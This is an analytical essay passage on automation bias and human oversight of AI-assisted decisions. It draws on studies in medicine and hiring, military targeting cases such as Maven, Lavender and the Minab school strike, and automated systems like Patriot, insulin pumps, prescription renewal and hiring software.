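Suppose the AI is right in 80% of cases, and doctors follow 90% of its right advice and 60% of its wrong advice. When they reject wrong advice, they find the correct diagnosis 70% of the time. Their accuracy is 77.6%. After a stern warning, they follow only 30% of the AI's wrong advice, but also only 80% of its right advice. They now catch 70% of the AI's errors instead of 40%, yet their accuracy falls to 73.8%.

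If the AI were right only half the time, the same warning would raise accuracy from 59% to 64.5%. Researchers plant many errors in their experiments to have enough to study. In Qazi's trial, half of the advice in the flawed group was wrong. A remedy that only makes people trust the AI less could therefore do well in such a trial and still harm patients in a hospital where the software is usually right.

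### Choosing job applicants with a biased AI

Hiring is different because the AI can be biased without any single recommendation being a mistake. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) reports a University of Washington experiment in which researchers analysed 1,526 decisions by 528 people recruited online. For each job, participants had four minutes to choose three of five male applicants for interview. Two were white, two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and all four were about equally qualified. The fifth was plainly unsuitable, and the researchers excluded any decision that selected him. Each remaining decision therefore had to favour one group, by choosing both of its applicants and only one from the other.

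The researchers simulated the AI's recommendations. For the moderate bias, they copied how strongly three real language models preferred white applicants, and also tested the same bias in reverse. For the severe bias, the simulated AI recommended both applicants from one group and neither from the other. The table shows the results for eight well-paid occupations, such as construction manager and nurse practitioner.

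| AI's advice | How often the AI favoured white applicants | How often people did |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| No racial preference | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white applicants | 74% | 75% |
| Moderate bias against white applicants | 26% | 25% |
| Only white applicants recommended | 100% | 90% |
| No white applicants recommended | 0% | 9% |

People's choices matched the AI's moderate bias almost exactly. They resisted its severe bias only about a tenth of the time, and slightly more often, 14% to 15% of the time, for the eight low-paid occupations. Even participants who rated the AI's recommendations as poor were much less likely to favour white applicants for well-paid jobs when it recommended none of them.

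The applicants were equally qualified, so someone who checked whether each recommended person could do the job would have found nothing wrong. The bias shows only across many decisions, which a recruiter filling one vacancy never sees. Because the AI never recommended an unqualified applicant, the experiment doesn't show that people would have accepted one on the AI's advice.

Participants took an implicit association test either before or after choosing applicants. The test uses how quickly people sort words and pictures to measure how closely they associate racial groups with high or low status. People who took it first selected candidates who went against the stereotype about 13% more often. Wilson and colleagues suggest this could make people more resistant to biased AI, but the evidence is weak. None of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. The effect they detected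 depended on the order of the tasks and the status of the job, so the test may have changed which applicants people preferred without making them follow the AI any less.

### Knowledge of AI and aircraft identification

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024), the military experiment with the largest sample, surveyed 9,000 adults from the general public in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. After some practice, respondents had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a partly or fully obscured aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received advice said to come from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right or wrong.

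Respondents switched answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. There were only two possible answers and half the advice was wrong, so the advice should have contradicted respondents about half the time. They may therefore have switched to the AI's answer in as many as 46% of disagreements.

Horowitz and Kahn expected people with a little knowledge of AI to rely on it most. They measured each person's background in AI with an index that combined knowledge, familiarity and experience. The estimated chance of switching answers after AI advice was 20% for people with the least background, 25% for those with a moderate amount and 16% for those with the most. These estimates fit the prediction, but few of the people with the most background were real experts. Only 25 of the roughly 9,000 respondents answered both factual questions about AI fully correctly.

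Switching less often isn't necessarily better, since half of the advice was right. Among people who had done badly in practice and had little background in AI, only about half of the switches that followed the advice corrected a wrong answer, while the rest replaced a right answer with a wrong one. The share of corrections rose to nearly 70% for people in this group with more background in AI. This suggests that knowing about AI can help people tell good advice from bad, as well as making them warier.

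Respondents also deferred to humans. They switched most often for a human analyst the researchers described as thoroughly tested and trained. When the researchers described testing and training as still under way, respondents were more willing to believe the AI than the human.

### Do explanations help people spot errors?

Explanations are meant to help doctors notice where the AI's reasoning goes wrong. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. One group worked alone, and the others saw GPT-4's advice in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning, or a ranked list of five diagnoses with a short justification for each.

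Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI. The gain was 5.0 points with the brief answer and 2.5 with the ranked list, both small enough to be due to chance. The researchers also counted how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as the AI, using the top-ranked diagnosis for the list. The ranges below depend on whether the explanation itself was correct.

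| Format of the advice | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little or no explanation | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 91–94% | 30% |
| Ranked list of five | 75–88% | 63–80% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors identify and correct the AI's errors, but their figures support this only in comparison with the list. Radiologists who saw the reasoning agreed with about as many wrong diagnoses as those who saw hardly any explanation. They did better than that group partly because they followed more of the correct advice, and partly because the AI was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step, against 75% when it answered briefly. The advantage remained after one statistical adjustment for the AI's accuracy. It disappeared when the researchers kept only the cases in which the AI was right in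 all three formats or wrong in all three, although this excluded many of the cases where the AI could make a difference.

The list of five diagnoses most reduced the radiologists' ability to catch the AI's errors. It left out the correct diagnosis in a fifth of the cases, and the researchers suggest that five options make a list look complete. The radiologists mostly chose the first item, even when it was wrong, though a list seems to leave more of the decision to the doctor than a single answer does.

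### Confidence displays

Software can also indicate which recommendations need a closer look. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this with 72 physicians trained in AI, again using six cases with errors planted in three. All the physicians could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating and a traffic light. Each rating was the average of ratings from three language models from different families. That group scored 7.6 points higher, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9.

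This is about half the size of the loss in the first Qazi trial, and a display is easy to add. But the test conditions favoured the display. Half of the advice was wrong, and the researchers had inserted the errors themselves, so the other models had little reason to share them. When a language model produces its own error, similar models may make the same mistake, and the light would then stay green. The single score for all six cases also combines errors caught with good advice accepted.

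People may also ignore an accurate warning. In the pathology study, the screen showed a confidence percentage and a label of "high" or "low" beside each prediction. The label was "low" on all six slides where the AI and a pathologist both missed a cancer. The less experienced pathologists followed the AI anyway, sometimes diagnosing the tissue as harmless. The specialists who misread these slides made less serious errors, such as calling a cancer a severe precancerous lesion.

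### Training, committing first and responsibility

The 20-hour course didn't prevent the losses in Qazi's first trial. The trial can't show whether the course reduced them, because every participant had taken it and there were no untrained physicians for comparison. There is better evidence that expertise in the task helps. In the mammography study, the very experienced radiologists got more than twice as many cases right after a wrong suggestion as the inexperienced ones, though they still got fewer than half right.

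Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's made the veterinary radiologists slightly less likely to follow its advice, whether the advice was good or bad. But answering first doesn't always keep people independent, since Horowitz and Kahn's respondents all did so and the advice still swayed some of them.

In a 2026 trial, *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, Liu and Wu randomly assigned physicians to four groups with different instructions about who was responsible for the diagnosis. They analysed the results of 96 physicians, 24 in each group. Each physician diagnosed ten written cases, saw advice from GPT-5.2 and could then revise their answers. The first group had no instructions about responsibility. The second read that the physician was fully responsible, and the third that the physician and the AI's developers shared responsibility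 equally. The fourth group, which the researchers call "dynamic responsibility", saw reminders of responsibility when the physician and the AI disagreed.

Physicians told they had full responsibility were right in 59.6% of cases, almost the same as the 59.2% for the group without instructions. Accuracy was 49.6% among those told that responsibility was shared equally, though chance could explain the drop. Physicians who got reminders at the moment of disagreement were right in 71.7% of cases, and their confidence also matched their accuracy more closely.

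A gain of 12.5 points from a few sentences on a screen would be remarkable, and the result needs repeating with more physicians. It is also odd that the equal and dynamic groups revised their answers about equally often, and more often than the other groups, yet the dynamic group scored 22 points higher than the equal group. If the AI was usually right, extra revisions towards its advice should have helped both. We can't tell from the final scores whether the dynamic group caught more of the AI's errors or accepted more of its good advice. The result for full responsibility is easier to interpret, and it is discouraging for hospitals that hope to make doctors check more carefully by telling them they will take the blame.

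Liu and Wu warn that doctors might stop noticing the reminders over time. How soon that happens may depend on how often the reminders appear. The pathologists disagreed with their AI on 32% of slides, so a reminder at every disagreement would have interrupted them that often. The pathologist was correcting a mistake by the AI in only about 30% of those disagreements.

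## Can checking keep up when AI speeds up everything else?

The physicians who accepted the errors planted in ChatGPT's output had about twelve minutes for each case. Military staff who check targets may have much less time, because software has sped up the stages around them.

Suppose a unit needs 15 minutes to find a target and prepare an attack, plus five minutes to check that the target is what it seems. If software cuts the first part to one minute, the check's share of the total time rises from a quarter to five-sixths, so a commander who wants to go faster has little else to cut. Even if the commander keeps the full check, one person can do only twelve an hour, however many targets the software generates. To check more targets, an army must add checkers or give each target less attention. Accounts of recent wars suggest that armies have tended to give each target less attention.

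### What Maven does

The Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir, is the US military's main AI targeting software. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how the Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed it through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. The exercises began with simple simulations and ended with units firing live rounds at practice targets. The table combines this account with the one in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026).

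| Stage | What Maven does | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Gathers data from satellites and other sensors, and highlights images that may show a target | Review the highlighted images |
| Fix and track | Combines the data and maps targets and friendly forces | Identify and locate each target |
| Target | Suggests targets, priorities and munitions, and sends requests up the chain of command | Select targets, check that they are lawful, and approve |
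| Engage | Passes the approved target to a firing unit | Fire |
| Assess | Stores damage assessments | Examine the damage |

With Maven, people keep a role at every stage but do much less work per target. Without it, staff collect the data, match munitions to targets and seek permission by hand, which is slow and error-prone. Albergotti reports that Maven cuts this work from hours or days to minutes.

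Accounts differ on how much of the work language models do. According to Albergotti, Anthropic's model Claude scans and summarises documents for Maven. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes a larger role, in which Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran.

Maven's published accuracy is less impressive than its speed. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data from a 2024 report in which Maven identified about 60% of objects correctly, compared with 84% for human analysts, and fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. Those figures are old, and newer algorithms may do better. During the exercises, soldiers noticed that an algorithm was getting worse as the weather changed, and they worked with its developers to improve it. That kind of correction depends on somebody having time to look closely at the images.

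### Seventy-two seconds per decision

In the exercises, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell with more than 2,000 staff. According to Probasco, many people consider that cell the most efficient in US military history. Army leaders hoped to go further and have firing units make 1,000 good decisions an hour, each choosing or dismissing a target.

If 20 people shared 1,000 decisions, each decision would get

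20 × 3,600 seconds / 1,000 = 72 seconds of one person's time.

If two people had to check every target separately, each would have 36 seconds per target. A staff of 2,000 would have two hours per decision. These figures are only an illustration, because the Army's hope applied to firing units in general, not one cell of 20.

Probasco's report doesn't give the number of wrong targets either cell chose. The general who championed the project judged its progress by targeting efficiency. The exercises are therefore good evidence that Maven saves labour, but they don't show how much of that labour had gone into checking.

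Staff can also average 72 seconds per target while spending much longer on some than on others. If they can dismiss 900 of the 1,000 in ten seconds each, they have ten and a half minutes for each of the other 100. Most busy units probably work roughly this way. This approach fails when a wrong target looks easy to judge, and a building that a database has listed as military for years looks much easier than a vehicle half-hidden under trees.

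Some checks take longer than ten minutes. Suppose a thorough check takes half an hour and 50 of the 1,000 targets are wrong. Twenty people can complete 40 checks in the hour. If they choose the 40 at random, they will find two wrong targets on average. If software flags suspicious targets for them and half of the 40 they check are wrong, they will find 20. The other 30 will still go through unless the army finds another 480 checkers or accepts fewer targets.

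### Lavender and the Gospel

The most detailed public account of very short checks comes from Israel's war in Gaza. The Israeli army has used a system called the Gospel to recommend buildings to attack, and reportedly one called Lavender to identify people. Aviv Kochavi, who led the army until 2023, said the army had once produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza, while the new system could produce 100 a day, which works out to about 730 times the earlier rate.

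The Israeli army has said that the Gospel recommends targets to analysts, and that the aim is for its recommendations to match what a person would identify. But in November 2023 an intelligence source told the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972* that staff worked quickly through a checklist, had no time to examine a target in depth, and felt that their superiors judged them by the number of targets they produced.

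In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation of Lavender in the same magazine, based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said the system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The army approved its wide use after staff checked a sample of several hundred names and found that about 90% were correct. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

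If that account is right, the check had almost no chance of catching the errors in the remaining 10%, because a man whom Lavender had wrongly linked to Hamas would pass it as easily as a real member. A longer check would have helped only if the officer had used the time to look at the evidence for that link.

The officers also said that early in the war the army allowed strikes expected to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant, and sometimes more than 100 for a senior commander. A fixed limit saves time but leaves the person reviewing a strike with less to decide.

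The army denied most of this. It said it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one, and that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said analysts examine each target independently and staff assess expected civilian harm case by case. Since the officers are anonymous and the army has not published its review records, outsiders can't establish how long a typical check took.

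### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, during morning classes. The school stood beside a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces. Just Security reports that three missiles struck the compound and that the second hit a prayer room where the principal had moved pupils after the first. Other accounts mention two missiles.

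Reported death tolls also vary. Iranian state media said 168 children and 14 adults died. A United Nations mission reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

The school building had once belonged to the base. Between 2013 and 2016, a fence went up between the school and the base, watchtowers came down and three public entrances opened. Commercial satellite images showed a sports field and brightly painted walls, and the school had had an online presence for years. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supplies target data to American commanders, still labelled the building as part of the base.

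The Pentagon has confirmed very little about how this happened. In March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an investigation led by a general from outside US Central Command (CENTCOM), the headquarters running the war, as the radio station WFMD reported. CENTCOM's commander said on 19 May that the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). In July, President Trump acknowledged that old intelligence or an American mistake might have been responsible, but doubted there could be a conclusive report. The findings were still unpublished in late October.

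Almost everything known about the causes therefore comes from people who spoke to journalists anonymously. On 11 March, The New York Times (2026) reported a preliminary military finding that the United States was responsible and had used outdated target data. Early accounts disagreed about what the attackers thought the building was. One source told the Washington Post, in an article carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), that the building was listed as a factory and was an approved target. Another knew of an arms depot in the area and wasn't sure whether the missiles had hit the school by mistake.

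Later reporting describes several missed chances to correct the label. According to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarised by The Decoder, an analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. The tool was not linked to the official target database, so the note never reached the commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating its entry. The database, which dates from the 1980s, still relies heavily on manual input, and its automated replacement is years late.

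The commanders may have had a more direct warning. Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, published by CNN in July, reported that critical databases warned users when intelligence on possible Iranian targets was severely out of date. Senior commanders bypassed the warnings and approved the strikes. Two sources said they did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the alerts appeared in the platform staff used to develop targets. Analysts had not been able to update everything before the attacks began.

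Target vetting, a further check that is optional under American doctrine, tests whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. CENTCOM reviewed its targets before the war, but the Los Angeles Times could not establish whether anyone had vetted this target. A former senior intelligence official told the paper that skipping vetting on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led the Pentagon's Maven project, said that a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting was a neglected career that had declined for two decades, and that he had struggled to find people for it as early as 2017.

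Albergotti describes a final human review that normally happens 24 to 48 hours before a strike. Reviewers who noticed something odd could ask for software to compare old and new satellite images. Without that comparison, they would have had little reason to doubt the label.

In September, Bloomberg published an investigation based partly on accounts from officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises it in a newsletter strongly opposed to the Trump administration. Its headline overstates the findings, which list AI as one cause alongside old intelligence and staff cuts. Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's civilian-protection staff by about 90%, CENTCOM's team had shrunk from ten people to one, and no civilian-protection official reviewed the site.

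Some CENTCOM staff had reportedly expected Maven to point out old or inconsistent intelligence, and it didn't. That looks like automation bias, but CNN reported that alerts did appear and commanders bypassed them. Both accounts could be true if the alerts went to different people or came from a different part of the system, and only the full investigation will probably resolve this.

### Did people make the error, or did speed?

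There is strong evidence that the error began with people. The false label was years old, and analysts had failed to correct it long before the war. Officials told The New York Times that the strike probably reflected a common human error. Lawfare also blames the Defense Department rather than the use of AI in the kill chain. Its examples include a 2021 American strike in Afghanistan that killed ten civilians, seven of them children, after a misidentification. In 1999, American forces bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly because of an outdated map.

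Albergotti goes further, arguing that AI would probably have avoided this mistake. The US military mostly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets, but the base at Minab would have been on a list compiled over many years. A closer look at satellite images or an internet search might have revealed the school, which appeared in Iranian business listings.

EconoTimes cites a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the school site as a target. That doesn't necessarily contradict Albergotti, because Maven could have recommended a site that people had already put on the list. According to Just Security, software that takes in an old label without checking it can make the label look like a new analytical result. An officer might then believe that two sources support the target when there is only one.

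The case for blaming speed is that haste kept the error from being corrected. American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. According to Bloomberg's sources, the order for such a large assault came in the last days of February, so staff had far less time to finalise targets than in past conflicts. They used Maven to cut the time for building and vetting target lists from hours to minutes. If CNN's sources are right, the warnings gave commanders a chance to stop the strike, but they went ahead to save time.

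A thorough check need not have delayed the war for long. If one analyst needs half an hour to compare old and new satellite images of a site and search for it online, checking 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, or one eight-hour day for about 63 analysts. Ten people would need a little over six working days, and one person more than twelve weeks. The half-hour is a guess, and CENTCOM's civilian-protection team had other duties, but a few staff could make a large difference. Analysts could also have done most of this work months earlier, because buildings, unlike rocket launchers, stay in place.

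People made the error, and haste seems to have removed at least one good chance to catch it. It is less clear how much of the haste was due to AI. Leaders chose the date and size of the attack, and a naval base near the Strait of Hormuz might have been an early target in a slower war too. Without Maven, though, they might not have been able to prepare so many targets by that date, and might have had to drop some or postpone the attack.

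Neither explanation excuses the commanders. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that relying on outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions, which the laws of war require. Just Security takes a similar view of the duty to verify, since the school was visible in unclassified images and the Americans had access to the area from above. It considers a war-crimes conviction unlikely without proof of intent, and a charge of dereliction of duty under American military law more realistic. Its analysis came out before CNN reported the bypassed warnings, which could matter legally because they bear on what the commanders knew.

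### Could software do more of the checking?

After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers missed. The company told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Targeting experts have also suggested automatic comparisons with public services such as Google Maps, with a person looking into any mismatch.

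Using software to flag targets for analysts to check would be well suited to catching errors like the one at Minab, where the correct information was public. It could also save analysts time. If the software flagged 200 of 1,000 targets and each check took half an hour, analysts would spend 100 hours instead of the 500 needed to check them all. The software would have to draw on sources other than the target database, because comparing a false label with itself can't reveal the error.

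More warnings would do little good if commanders could bypass those too. The pathologists who ignored a "low confidence" label could also have looked again but didn't. A stricter system could block a strike until a named person had recorded a recent image of the site and resolved the warning. That would sometimes delay a lawful strike, which might be a serious problem if the target is a mobile launcher but rarely if it is a building that has stood for ten years.

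The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body in the House of Representatives, took up these questions on 16 September in its hearing *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). Witnesses included representatives of Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports their warning that a person's approval may not be enough to keep decisions under human control. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, claims more broadly in its visual project *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain* that armies are handing life-and-death decisions to flawed technology. By most accounts, people still made those decisions at Minab, but they relied on information they had not properly checked.

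Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace questions whether the speed is worth having. He says in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) that armies use these systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible, and that leaders have confused speed and scale with victory. American and Israeli forces had hit 13,000 targets after a month, yet Iran was still attacking American forces and oil tankers in November. That doesn't show that fewer strikes would have worked better. But if striking the thousandth target of the day adds little to the chance of winning, delaying that strike for a proper check loses little.

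### Checking after the strike

Fast targeting also makes assessment more urgent, because a fault in the process can affect many more strikes before anyone finds it. The American military assesses a strike's damage in up to three stages. According to CNN's sources, staff finished the first two within a week of the Minab strike and concluded that the United States had hit the school. The third is normally a DIA review of all the relevant intelligence, but nobody had ordered it by early July.

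One US official told CNN that the independent investigation was meant to replace it and was taking time because the failures went back years. The sources replied that both could have gone ahead at once. They also said that CENTCOM had given only a handful of officers access to the interviews with those involved, while other commanders were still choosing targets in Iran.

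## Can a machine carry out the decision once a person has made it?

Execution is often the stage that a machine can take over most safely, provided that a person has really made the choice and the facts are unlikely to change before it takes effect. Software that also picks the target, the dose or the applicant is making part of the decision. The missiles that struck the school in Minab went where people had sent them. A human pilot aiming at the same coordinates might have hit the same building, because the mistake was in the target data. Yet much of the public debate about autonomous weapons concerns the moment of firing, as if having a person fire the weapon were the main safeguard.

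### A specific choice or a general permission

When an officer approves an attack on one particular launcher, the missile that homes in on it carries out the officer's decision. If the officer instead lets a drone destroy any launcher it finds in a valley over the next hour, the drone has to decide which vehicles are launchers. The officer has approved a rule, as with the coastal patrol that Directive 3000.09 can allow, and the drone chooses the targets.

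In civilian decisions too, a machine can carry out a person's choice or make the choice itself. A nurse can set a pump to give ten units of insulin, or a doctor can let the pump calculate every dose. A recruiter who has rejected forty applicants can have software send the emails, but an employer that tells the software to reject anyone it scores below 60 has let it decide whom to reject.

The less precisely a person's instruction determines what happens in each case, the more of the choice moves to the machine. Two well-made programs told to "reject applicants without a nursing licence" would reject the same people, because the instruction leaves almost nothing to judge. If they were told to "reject applicants who are unlikely to do well", they could produce two very different lists.

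### Four conditions

Four conditions help to decide whether a machine can safely act without a person:

- whether anyone can undo the act
- how long passes between the decision and its effect
- whether the relevant facts can change in that time
- whether a person can still stop it

The facts are more likely to change the longer a strike is delayed after approval, so shortening the delay can protect civilians better than adding a supervisor. Suppose civilian cars pass a parked launcher at random, on average once every 20 minutes. The chance that at least one arrives within *t* minutes of the approval is 1 − e^(−*t*/20), which is under 1% for a delay of ten seconds and 95% for a delay of an hour. If somebody watches throughout the hour and calls off the attack in nine out of ten cases where a car arrives, there is still a 9.5% chance of endangering a car. That is more than ten times the risk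 of the ten-second strike, even though nobody can stop the ten-second strike once it is approved.

| Case | Can anyone undo it? | Time from decision to effect | Can the facts change? | Can a person stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone that steers itself at the end | No | Seconds | A little | Often not, once jamming cuts the link |
| Patriot missile defence | No | Seconds to minutes | A little, but the identification may be wrong | Yes, briefly |
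| Automated insulin delivery | Partly, by eating sugar | Minutes to hours | Constantly | Yes, if the patient is awake |
| AI prescription renewal | Usually, if somebody notices | Days to months | Yes | Yes: patient, pharmacist or doctor |
| Automatic job rejection | Yes, until the job is filled | As long as the employer likes | Rarely | Yes, but few people look |

### Drones that steer themselves in the final seconds

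Ukrainian pilots fly small attack drones by video, and Russian jamming often cuts the radio link as the drone nears its target. With terminal guidance, the pilot locks on to a vehicle on the screen, and an onboard computer then tracks it in the camera image and steers towards it without the link. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS, in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), put the success rate of drones with autonomous navigation at around 70% to 80%, compared with 10% to 20% without it.

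A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers the last 500 metres in 18 seconds. If cars pass as often as in the example above, the chance that one arrives in that time is about 1.5%. Nobody can undo the strike, and the pilot may be unable to call it off, but the pilot chose this vehicle moments earlier and very little can have changed. The main new danger is that the tracker switches to a similar shape nearby. A drone that lost its target and searched for another would be a different case, because no person would have chosen the second vehicle.

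### Patriot and the friendly-fire deaths of 2003

Patriot, the US Army's air and missile defence system, can fire under a general permission. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report from the American advocacy group ARI, lists it among weapons that have for decades been able to select and engage targets under defined conditions. John Hawley, a psychologist who worked on Patriot for the Army, described its two modes in a 2017 essay for CNAS. In semi-automatic mode the crew orders each launch, and in automatic mode the system fires unless the crew stops it. Launches are automated for speed. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* points out that involving a person introduces a lag, which makes a successful intercept less likely.

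During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot missile batteries appear to have shot down nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. They also shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew, according to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*, which summarises a Defense Science Board report. In another incident, a Patriot battery mistakenly tracked an American fighter, which bombed a radar in response. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory put the friendly-fire rate at 18% of engagements, which matches two friendly aircraft out of eleven targets shot down.

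The two cases differ, although people often cite both as warnings against automatic firing. In the first, the system classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. According to FlightGlobal's (2004) report on the British inquiry, the aircraft's friend-or-foe transponder had probably lost power. The battery was in "autonomous mode", which here seems to mean without its communications link. The American inquiry concluded that the crew "fired in perceived self-defense" and followed existing procedures, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). So a person at the engage stage accepted a false identification.

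In the second case, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database, a battery mistook the F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile and told its headquarters, which made the same mistake. Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018) adds that an officer then told the battery to bring its launchers to "ready". Nobody meant this as an order to fire, but the system was in automatic mode and fired. If the crew had needed to order the launch, they would have had one more chance to question the track, but they might well have fired anyway because headquarters also reported a missile.

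The science board put much of the blame on the difficulty of tracking one missile among hundreds of friendly aircraft. If 1,000 aircraft fly for every missile, a system that mistakes one aircraft in 1,000 for a missile will raise as many false alarms as true ones. The same system would be much safer in a sky with no friendly aircraft. The permission to shoot down "incoming missiles" is therefore narrow in that sky, but it leaves the machine a difficult judgment in a crowded one.

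After the loss of the F/A-18, American commanders barred crews from using the fully automatic mode, according to Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile*. That restored a person's power to stop a launch but didn't guarantee that the person would use it well. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by Widgets Alone* reports that the general in charge of air defence artillery worried about the crews' "unwarranted trust in automation". In a heavy missile attack, the restriction could also slow the response and lead to deaths.

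### Insulin every few minutes

Automated insulin delivery lets a machine control the dose of a drug that can kill. People with type 1 diabetes need insulin because their bodies make little or none. A sensor under the skin measures glucose every five minutes, and software adjusts the flow from a pump without anyone approving each change. With most systems, the patient still enters meals.

Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues (2019), in *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes*, gave 112 people an automated insulin system and 56 people a pump and sensor without the automation. The first group's time in the target glucose range rose from 61% to 71%, while the second group's stayed at 59%. After adjustment, the difference was 11 percentage points, or about 2.6 hours a day. No one in either group had severe low blood sugar. One person using the automated system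 developed ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, after the equipment that carries insulin into the body failed.

*Multicenter, Randomized Trial of a Bionic Pancreas in Type 1 Diabetes* (2022) tested a system that takes over more of the work. Patients entered their body weight at the start and, instead of counting carbohydrates, described each meal as usual, larger or smaller. Their average HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar over about three months, fell from 7.9% to 7.3%, while the group on standard care stayed at 7.7%. Severe low blood sugar was more frequent with the device, at 17.7 events per 100 person-years against 10.8 with standard care, though chance could explain the difference.

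These results complicate the condition about changing facts. A machine can keep up with a diabetic's changing blood sugar because it measures it far more often than a person could, even overnight. The patient still has to tell the pump about changes it can't detect in advance, such as a planned run. Stopping the pump doesn't undo a dose, because insulin already in the body keeps working for hours. The patient can eat sugar to counteract it, which makes a mistake easier to survive if the patient notices in time.

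### Is renewing a prescription execution?

In January 2026, Utah began letting a company called Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. The programme covers about 190 common drugs for long-term conditions and excludes opioid painkillers, drugs for attention deficit disorder and injections.

Renewing a prescription requires a new judgment that nothing relevant has changed, even though it looks like carrying out a doctor's original decision. Months may have passed, and a patient whose kidneys have deteriorated may need a lower dose, while another may have started a drug that interacts dangerously with the old one. The AI can make this judgment well only if the patient or the medical record supplies the information. The programme does better on the other conditions. Most of the drugs on its list act slowly enough for a pharmacist, a doctor or the patient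 to catch a mistake, and excluding opioids removes some of the worst possible errors. Refusing to renew can also do harm, since patients who run out of a blood-pressure drug may stop taking it.

Under the programme, doctors review the first 250 renewals in each drug class before the AI proceeds alone. If they find no errors, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1.2%. A rate of 1.2% would still mean about 120 errors in 10,000 renewals, and the first 250 patients may not resemble later ones.

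Doctronic reported to the state that its software's treatment plans matched doctors' in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases. This is encouraging evidence of the software's medical knowledge, but urgent care is a different task from renewing prescriptions, and agreement with doctors doesn't measure patient outcomes. A better test of the programme would be how often it renewed a drug that a doctor would have stopped, and what then happened to the patient.

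### Automatic rejection and *Mobley v. Workday*

Sending a rejection email needs a person less than any other act discussed here. The facts about an applicant rarely change within a week, and an employer can withdraw the rejection until somebody else has the job. The employer can also hold all rejections until the vacancy closes, with almost no downside, which gives a recruiter time to check them. But applicants seldom learn why they were rejected, so they can't point out mistakes, and recruiters have little reason to check.

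A central question in *Mobley v. Workday*, a lawsuit in federal court in California, is whether the software only sends rejections or also decides on them. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's recruitment software and got none of them. He says one rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

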